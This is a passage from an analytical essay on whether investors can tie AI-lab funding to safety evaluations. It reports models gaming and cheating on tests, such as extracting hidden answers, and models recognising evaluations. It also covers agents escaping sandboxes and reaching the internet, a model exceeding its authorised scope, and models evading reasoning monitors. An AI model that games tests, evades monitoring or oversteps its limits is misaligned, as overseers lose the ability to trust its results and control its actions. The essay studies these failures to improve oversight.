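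In Anthropic's case, the milestones don't measure what the laboratory does. Anthropic could receive the full amount, or nothing because Amazon's construction was late, regardless of how good its safeguards are. The money is probably staged so that Anthropic has cash at about the time it has to pay for the new capacity, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to safety.

New capacity also calls for a fresh shutdown test, because a laboratory with twice the chips can run twice as many agents.

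A funding agreement could combine the two kinds of check. Suppose the laboratory could draw $4 billion for each new gigawatt, but only after running a shutdown drill across the enlarged site and showing that its software rejected any training run without the required approvals. If each chip cost $2 an hour and drew 2 kilowatts including cooling, a drill that left the new gigawatt idle for a week would cost about $168 million, or roughly 4% of the payment. The laboratory could reduce this by testing one part of the site at a time, then running a shorter drill at full scale.

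### The investors' reasons

Investors have good reasons to prefer commercial milestones. A court can easily determine whether a company has filed to list its shares. If $35 billion depended instead on whether a laboratory had made a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk was contained, the threshold in Anthropic's policy, each side would hire experts and the case might last years. The laboratory couldn't plan its spending in the meantime.

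An investor would probably also judge the safety evidence badly. A cloud company or an investment group may employ few people who can tell whether a safety case is sound or only well written, so it could stop a safe project or endorse an unsafe one. And reliable funding lets a laboratory hire safety researchers on long contracts and reserve computing power for them, whereas a laboratory that has to win its next payment every few months may cut any work that doesn't improve the product.

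The argument about enforcement applies to a listing but not to AGI, which is harder to identify than many safety failures. It is much easier, for example, to check whether a payment system refused a $51 refund. Amazon's contract with OpenAI also contains many of the provisions that a safety condition would need. Before each purchase, OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must certify that the company has kept its promises to Amazon. OpenAI must also try to report certain undisclosed events within two business days of its senior managers learning of them. Investors could also require a certificate from an outside evaluator and make any escape from a test environment a reportable event.

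With a named evaluator, the investor wouldn't have to judge the evidence itself, but it could still waive the condition and might have strong reasons to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic had grown to more than $70 billion, and that gains on it made up more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon also sells computing to OpenAI under agreements worth $138 billion. A failed safety test at either laboratory could reduce Amazon's cloud sales and the value of the shares Amazon holds. These interests are a reason to give the waiver decision to someone else, or to forbid waivers for the most serious failures, but not to leave safety out of the contract.

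The argument about steady funding is weaker, because a payment that arrives only when a model reaches some capability is not steady. Payments on fixed dates would be steadier. The published terms also don't reserve any of the money for safety. If a laboratory spent 5% of a $35 billion tranche on safety, it would have $1.75 billion for that work and $33.25 billion for everything else, including more capable models for the safety staff to test. An investor who finds this argument convincing could require in the contract that a minimum share be spent on safety.

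### What a capability payment rewards

Suppose an investor will pay a laboratory $1 billion once its agents can carry out a week-long research project without human approval. The laboratory can rush, or take six months longer and spend $40 million on safeguards. Each month of delay costs it $15 million, roughly a month's interest on $1 billion at 20% a year. The chance of a serious accident is 10% if the laboratory rushes and 2% if it is careful. An accident would cost the laboratory $200 million and outsiders $2 billion.

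If the investor pays for capability alone, rushing is worth $980 million to the laboratory (1,000 − 0.1 × 200) and the careful plan is worth $866 million (1,000 − 90 − 40 − 0.02 × 200). The laboratory therefore gains $114 million by giving its agents autonomy early, while the expected harm to outsiders rises by $160 million, from $40 million to $200 million.

Now suppose that the payment and the agents' autonomy also depend on passing a safety test. The careful laboratory always passes, and the rushed one passes 30% of the time. With only one attempt, rushing is worth $294 million (0.3 × 980), so the laboratory does better by taking the extra six months.

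The rule on second attempts can reverse this result. If a laboratory that rushes and fails can still do the careful work and collect the full payment, rushing first is worth $900 million (294 + 0.7 × 866), because the early attempt costs nothing and might succeed. Deducting $100 million from the payment after a failed attempt lowers this to $830 million, and the careful plan is again the better choice.

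| What the investor pays for | Value of rushing first | Value of being careful from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | $980 million | $866 million |
| Capability and safety, one attempt | $294 million | $866 million |
| Capability and safety, free second attempt | $900 million | $866 million |
| Capability and safety, $100 million deduction after a failure | $830 million | $866 million |

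Any deduction above about $49 million would be enough in this example. In practice, though, a careful laboratory would sometimes fail too, and would then lose money because of an error in the test. The test also has to be hard enough that a rushed agent has no more than an 88% chance of passing. Otherwise, the laboratory would rush even with only one attempt.

Larger payments create stronger incentives. At the same rate, delaying a $35 billion payment by a month would cost a laboratory $525 million. If the undisclosed milestone in Amazon's contract was a capability, OpenAI had a similar incentive to reach it early until July 2026. Amazon removed that incentive by paying in full, but it could then no longer withhold the money over a later safety failure.

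The example assumes that the laboratory can't replace the money. If, after failing the test, it could immediately raise $900 million from another investor who required no test, and give its agents autonomy anyway, rushing would be worth $910 million (0.3 × 980 + 0.7 × 880), more than the careful plan. Frontier laboratories have other backers. Amazon's conditional $35 billion was only 29% of OpenAI's $122 billion round, and Fortune reports that Alphabet committed a further $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026.

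A safety condition would therefore work better if all the investors in a round adopted it together. In OpenAI's case, the investors could put it in their share-purchase agreement with the company, which Amazon's contract refers to. A laboratory that failed the test would then have to find new investors, who would probably ask why the first group had stopped paying.

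## Whether evaluations can support a funding decision

Staging added £63 million to the value of the £100 million project because its £10 million test was never wrong. If the gate instead passes 90% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones, then out of 100 projects like this one (30 sound and 70 unsound), it passes 27 sound projects and 14 unsound ones. The staged project is then worth 0.27 × (250 − 90) − 0.14 × 90 − 10 = £20.6 million, down from £38 million. About a third of the projects that pass (14 of 41) are unsound.

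A funder should still prefer this gate to none, since committing the full sum loses £25 million on average. But the £20.6 million gain leaves out harm to other people. If each unsound project that passes does £*H* million of damage to outsiders, the expected harm is £0.14*H* million, which cancels the gain once *H* reaches about 147. With the £500 million of damage assumed earlier, the staged project is worth −£49.4 million and full commitment is worth −£375 million, so the right decision would be to refuse the project.

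The chance that a passing project is sound also depends on what share of the projects reaching the gate are sound. If 90% of them were sound, only about 2% of those that passed the same test would be unsound.

### Moving the threshold

The funder can make the test harder to pass, which reduces false passes but increases false stops. The pass rates below are made up, but most tests involve this trade-off.

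| Threshold | Sound projects passed | Unsound projects passed | Unsound share of passes | Value to the funder | Value to society if an unsound pass does £500 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97% | 40% | 49% | £11.4 million | −£128.6 million |
| Original | 90% | 20% | 34% | £20.6 million | −£49.4 million |
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 14% | £20.5 million | £3.0 million |
| Very strict | 40% | 1% | 6% | £8.6 million | £5.1 million |

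Moving from the original threshold to the strict one stops nine of the 30 sound projects instead of three. The funder's finances barely change, because the savings on unsound projects almost cancel the lost profits, but society gains £52 million. A funder who doesn't have to pay for harm to outsiders therefore has no financial reason to choose the strict threshold. The very strict threshold stops 18 sound projects and gains society only another £2 million, so a modest error in the estimate of harm could make it worse for society than the strict one.

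To use such a table, the funder has to know how often the test passes unsound systems. Nobody can look up that rate, because there is no long record of frontier models that passed a safety test and later turned out to be unsound. The next best evidence is about how well current evaluations measure what they are meant to measure.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

The time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is one of the most widely cited measures of AI autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human times.

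On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

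Suppose a funder will let a model do research unattended only if its time horizon is below 40 hours, on the theory that a weaker model can do less damage. GPT-5.6 Sol passes under the first rule and fails under the other two. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon and passes this gate more easily. At a capability milestone, which requires a high horizon, the developer would want cheating counted as success. Either contract needs to specify how cheating is counted before anyone runs the test.

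METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. That seems a reasonable judgement, but it is very different from comparing a number with a threshold.

Measurements can be unreliable even without cheating. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take that long. That is after an expansion that, according to METR (2026), raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a threshold were set anywhere in that range,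 a model could wrongly pass or fail by chance.

The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks, and doubts that we can learn much from the results. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), suggests he is partly right. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore looks fairly solid, but a gate depends on the horizons themselves, which are less certain.

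Funders of ordinary business agents, by contrast, need to know what a system does nearly every time, but METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

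*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newer results on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information and puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week.

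Success rates look much lower inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's test tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so both sets of results could be right. But a funder who set a gate using one set would be badly misled about how agents perform on the other kind of task.

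### Coding tests with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to fix each one without seeing the tests that check its work. OpenAI helped create the set and used scores like these to track autonomous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82, often because the tests required details missing from the instructions. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the problem descriptions, which suggests the models had seen this material in training.

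OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but had to withdraw the recommendation by July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. It might have guessed unstated requirements, seen the answers before, or submitted an incomplete fix that a weak test accepted.

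Some models had looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When Cursor blocked those histories and restricted internet access, one Claude model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

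A contract signed in March 2026 that released money when a model scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro would have followed OpenAI's advice at the time. The same model would have passed under one of Cursor's two sets of conditions and failed under the other. Four months later, the contract would have depended on a benchmark that OpenAI no longer supported. A gate that uses a public benchmark needs a rule for replacing the benchmark, and the developer should not choose the replacement.

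Even with better benchmarks, success on a valid test would prove that a model can do something, but failure might only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In an initial test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. After other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A gate that required a score below 10% would have passed this model on the initial test because of the testers' inadequate tools.

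### Models that recognise a test

A score is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it notices the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can recognize evaluations. They assembled 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed transcripts to 12 models and asked which kind each one was, using up to five questions selected for each model.

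*EvalDetectBench* reports its results as AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results show only that models can recognise many tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour when they do.

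*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well in all six. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. A funder planning a gate for next year should probably expect the problem to get worse, though the evidence doesn't support thezvi's stronger conclusion that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

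Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Of the 3,000 clean runs at gate 3, only the 600 it took for real work are evidence of how it behaves there. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Running more of the same tests lowers that bound slowly, or not at all if the model recognises every test. The funder also wouldn't know what share of the tests the model had recognised.

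METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. If a gate released funding when the number of incidents fell, a project would get the money whether its models had improved or had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

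### What money does to a score

The problems described so far could occur even if nobody cared about the result. Tying payment to a score also gives the developer a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which may not be to make the system safer. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

The easiest way to pass is often to train on tasks that resemble the test. If this raised the share of unsound projects that pass the £10 million test from 20% to about 53%, and the share of sound projects that pass stayed the same, the staged project would be worth nothing to the funder, even before counting any harm to others. The funder might well take the higher pass rate for progress, because the test itself would look unchanged.

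Training to a test can also do good, which makes it hard to forbid. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This presumably made Gemini safer, but a low score on those topics would now be weaker evidence of how it behaves on untested ones.

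Developers can also choose favourable conditions. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds this work, notes that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record the conditions. Reporting the best of several combinations of prompt, tools and time limit has the same effect as reporting the best of several attempts at gate 3. With five independent tries, an unsound system's chance of passing the £10 million test rises from 20% to 67%, and the staged project loses £4.4 million on average even though almost every sound system passes. Results from five real set-ups would be more alike than results from five independent tries, so the true effect is probably smaller.

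The third route is influence over the evaluators. NPR interviewed several of them in late September for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its public release. It narrowed its assessment and then got four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, and that he expected the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

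An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI had the right to review METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Deeper access doesn't fully solve this problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions in a November study of the company.

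None of this shows that an evaluator has reported a false result. But a "pass" is hard for a funder to interpret, because both thorough and hurried evaluations can produce one.

### Can better tests fix this?

Secret tests are worth having because they make it harder for a model to rely on memorised answers. They do less to prevent cheating. METR keeps many of its tasks private, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to extract their hidden answers. Secret tests also don't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, and they become less secret over time because a developer learns something from each failed attempt. The funder would need new tasks for every gate and, judging by OpenAI's audits, would have to pay several engineers to check them.

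Using more than one kind of evidence seems better in theory. Suppose the funder spends another £10 million of the budget on a second test, with the same error rates, for projects that pass the first. If the two tests make independent errors, 81% of sound projects and only 4% of unsound ones pass both. The project is then worth £25 million to the funder and, if each unsound pass causes £500 million of harm, £11 million to society. This is better than the result at any threshold in the earlier table.

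If the second test catches only half of the unsound projects that fooled the first, society loses £13.4 million instead. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the tests fail for different reasons. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that combined three different kinds of evidence, namely task scores, an AI review of the model's written reasoning, and a list of assurances from OpenAI. The review caught many cases of cheating. But a model that can recognise tests and evade monitoring of its reasoning could fool both the task tests and the review, and the assurances come from the developer.

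A funder can leave a margin below the threshold. If the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3, a funder who wants to be fairly sure that a model's true horizon is under 40 hours would need a measured value under about 17 hours. If the developer will keep upgrading the model during the next stage, the margin also has to cover that growth. Faisal reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a stage of that length would halve the limit to about 9 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, would meet the first limit but not the second. But a margin works only if someone can estimate how wrong the measurement might be, and an interval that extends to 11,400 hours is too wide to set a useful one.

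Limited pilots avoid much of the trouble with artificial tests. In the first stage, the refund agent drafts responses to real customer complaints, so it has few signs that it is being tested. A pilot can still miss rare failures, and the agent might behave differently when paying refunds than when drafting responses. A pilot also exposes people to any failures, so it needs a limit on damage that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

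The easiest thing to change is who pays the evaluator. The retailer already pays the outside testers directly, whatever they find, and a large investor could do the same. Philanthropy has begun to help, but the three evaluation grants that Founders Pledge describes total $763,000, which is little for a field that has to keep up with frontier laboratories. Money alone wouldn't have given SecureBio another 16 days with Astra. An investor would have more bargaining power than a non-profit before the money is paid, and could use the funding contract to require those days and the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions.

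### Which decisions the evidence can support

Present evaluations are good enough for the refund agent at gate 3. Clerks can tell whether a refund was wrong, the test resembles the real work, and the retailer can count errors. The payment system also caps losses at $500,000 a month, even if all 10,000 payments of $50 were fraudulent. At gate 4 the maximum loss rises to $20 million a month, twice the whole project budget, so the retailer has to rely much more on the tests and should raise the limits gradually.

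Evaluations can also support a decision to stop a frontier project or demand stronger safeguards. If a model breaks out of its test environment, its developer learns that the isolation isn't good enough, even if the rest of the test is flawed. Evaluations can also give a funder some evidence about misuse by amateurs, since professional testers with better access should find most of what amateurs would find. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the same holds for governments with large budgets and specialised staff, or for attackers who have stolen the model.

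Evaluations can't support a claim that a frontier model will not act against its developers. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would do so if it saw a safe opportunity. Suppose also that a trustworthy model always passes the behavioural tests, while an untrustworthy one recognises most of them and passes 95% of the time. After a clean result, the funder's estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

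Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, is more optimistic about current models. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that they don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. This should lower a funder's estimate of that risk in those models. But a tranche for further training pays for a model that doesn't exist yet, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests on one model can't reliably predict what the next will be able to do.

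A funder could instead tie that tranche to the isolation and monitoring checks from the 10,000-chip example, which don't require testers to know the model's goals. The funder would have to repeat these checks as training continued, since a stronger model may get past controls that contained the current one.

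## Whether a decision to stop holds when money is waiting

A bad test result stops a project only if somebody acts on it. By the time the result arrives, that person has usually spent a lot of money and told colleagues the project will work.

Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping can't recover it. Suppose the retailer has spent $5 million by gate 4, and new tests suggest that the refund agent will save only $4 million over its lifetime. If finishing it would take another $5 million, the retailer should stop. The same would be true if it had already spent $50 million, but stopping would be harder because someone would have to account for the larger sum.

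### Why people keep paying

The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a finance executive dividing $20 million of research money between two company divisions. Half had earlier chosen which division got a first payment of $10 million, while the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly.

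Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it an average of $13.1 million in imaginary money, while students who took over the division after someone else had picked it gave it $9.4 million. When the division did well, the averages were $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Any good reasons to help a struggling division applied equally to both groups, so they can't explain why the students who felt responsible gave it $3.7 million more.

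Banks show a similar pattern with real money. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted that a bank would recognize and write off more bad loans. The owners may have brought in new managers to do this, so the study is weaker evidence than the experiment about what individual managers feel.

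This is a good reason to keep a project's sponsor from deciding at its gates. It also suggests that an independent decider becomes less independent over time. By gate 4, the retailer's head of finance has approved three payments and is in much the same position as Staw's students. Under the retailer's budget, the board's risk committee decides at that gate, and it approved none of those payments.

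Formal reviews don't solve the problem by themselves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checks what weapons programmes know when they pass the Pentagon's decision points. Its standards are those of successful commercial firms, which would want to know by then that the technology works, the design is stable and the factory can build the product reliably. The 2008 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* found that none of the 72 programmes it assessed had met all these standards on time. Costs across the Pentagon's 95 major programmes had risen $295 billion (26%) above the first estimates, and the average delay was 21 months.

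GAO's 2006 edition reported that development costs grew by an average of 4.8% in programmes that began with mature technology and 34.9% in those that did not. Part of the gap probably exists because the most ambitious weapons need the newest technology. GAO's standards were also stricter than the Pentagon's own, so officials could often ignore them without a formal waiver. If a safety gate has no written threshold, managers could likewise hold the review on time and approve the project even though the evidence is missing.

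### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

Frontier laboratories made at least four decisions in the second half of 2026 that show how they behave when stopping is expensive.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Followed the break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks of training; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller runs and checks on safeguards came first |
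| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days of training and internal use | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn | A decision to require higher standards, with no incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

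OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), but the September pause is more informative because OpenAI later explained what it did with the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

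The pause clearly improved security. The decision to restart is harder to judge because, as the Associated Press reported in September, OpenAI had promised only to wait until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Afterwards, it said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect too late. Those risks may be acceptable, but if OpenAI had written down a threshold in September, it would have had to accept them before it knew the results.

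OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. For the previous three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported on a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

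Outsiders can only estimate the cost of these pauses. At $2 per chip-hour, an 11-day pause would cost about $53 million for every 100,000 chips affected, less the value of any other work OpenAI ran on them.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a harder decision, because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers had raised the safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that exceeds its instructions is likely to annoy customers, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The decision stopped one version, and OpenAI has since reported on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

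OpenAI made all three decisions itself, and as far as the public record shows, nobody outside the company had to agree before it resumed.

### Anthropic's delay in two documents

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it lists its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company disclosed there that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

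The shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei described the delay again in his essay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph. He now said the delay would last "at least six weeks" and was meant to improve the model's alignment as well as its security. He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

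The two accounts give compatible lengths for the delay but differ more on the reasons for it. Either Anthropic added alignment as a reason in the five weeks between them, or it left alignment out of the relevant passage in the prospectus. The prospectus also presented the delay as a risk that might reduce profits, while the later account presented it as evidence of responsible leadership.

Anthropic told investors about the delay in its prospectus, before they bought the shares, which counts against the suspicion that it invented the delay after listing to look responsible. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, and for this reason even Tech Trenches, a technology blog that is very critical of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The risk of legal action discourages false statements, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked them.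 The cover of the filing, called an *S-1*, carries a notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, and its current policy probably didn't require this delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi) concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and thinks the whole industry must act together. A six-week delay is compatible with that position if the company expects to keep its place among competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

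Longer delays would put a lot of revenue at risk. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Since late 2025, the company has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs.

Investors did not visibly punish the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. But Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

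### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so the delay did not affect the products it was about to sell.

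A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of training. In that case, a schedule it would have followed anyway could pass for a sacrifice. Another commenter thinks a false claim this public would produce a whistleblower. That is plausible, given that a safety employee at the company said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. But a whistleblower can expose a lie much more easily than a weak standard for restarting, since colleagues may honestly disagree about the standard.

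Anthropic responds partly by pointing to its record. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. For example, he said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. He also accepts part of the criticism. He doesn't think the public should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants outside evaluators and a law.

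A laboratory could make a pause fairly easy to check. Before the pause began, it could give an evaluator the planned start date, a list of the work it would stop and the test it would have to pass to resume. The evaluator could then compare the list with the software records that show which jobs ran on which chips. The laboratory would not have to publish trade secrets. This would not prove that the laboratory was sincere about the original date, but it is harder to invent a schedule for an outsider months in advance than to describe one afterwards.

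### Who should have the power to stop

A board committee can act quickly and see confidential evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members belong to the organisation whose plans they would be stopping. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give authority over certain board seats to trustees with no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good body for general governance but not for AI safety. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School calls the danger "a governance issue" because Anthropic is asking investors to fund increasingly autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

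Investors in the largest laboratories are probably too late to influence them by withholding money. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and the listing raised another $81 billion. Withholding a tranche of a few billion would hardly affect its next training run. Amazon has already paid OpenAI in full. An investor would have much more influence over a young laboratory that needed the next payment to pay its staff.

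Embedded evaluators have better access to evidence than an investor and less reason to want the project to pass. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI approves the employees it may talk to |
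| Goodfire | Analyses what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Has a narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access Transluce receives is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of confidential information. In return, Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)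 describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

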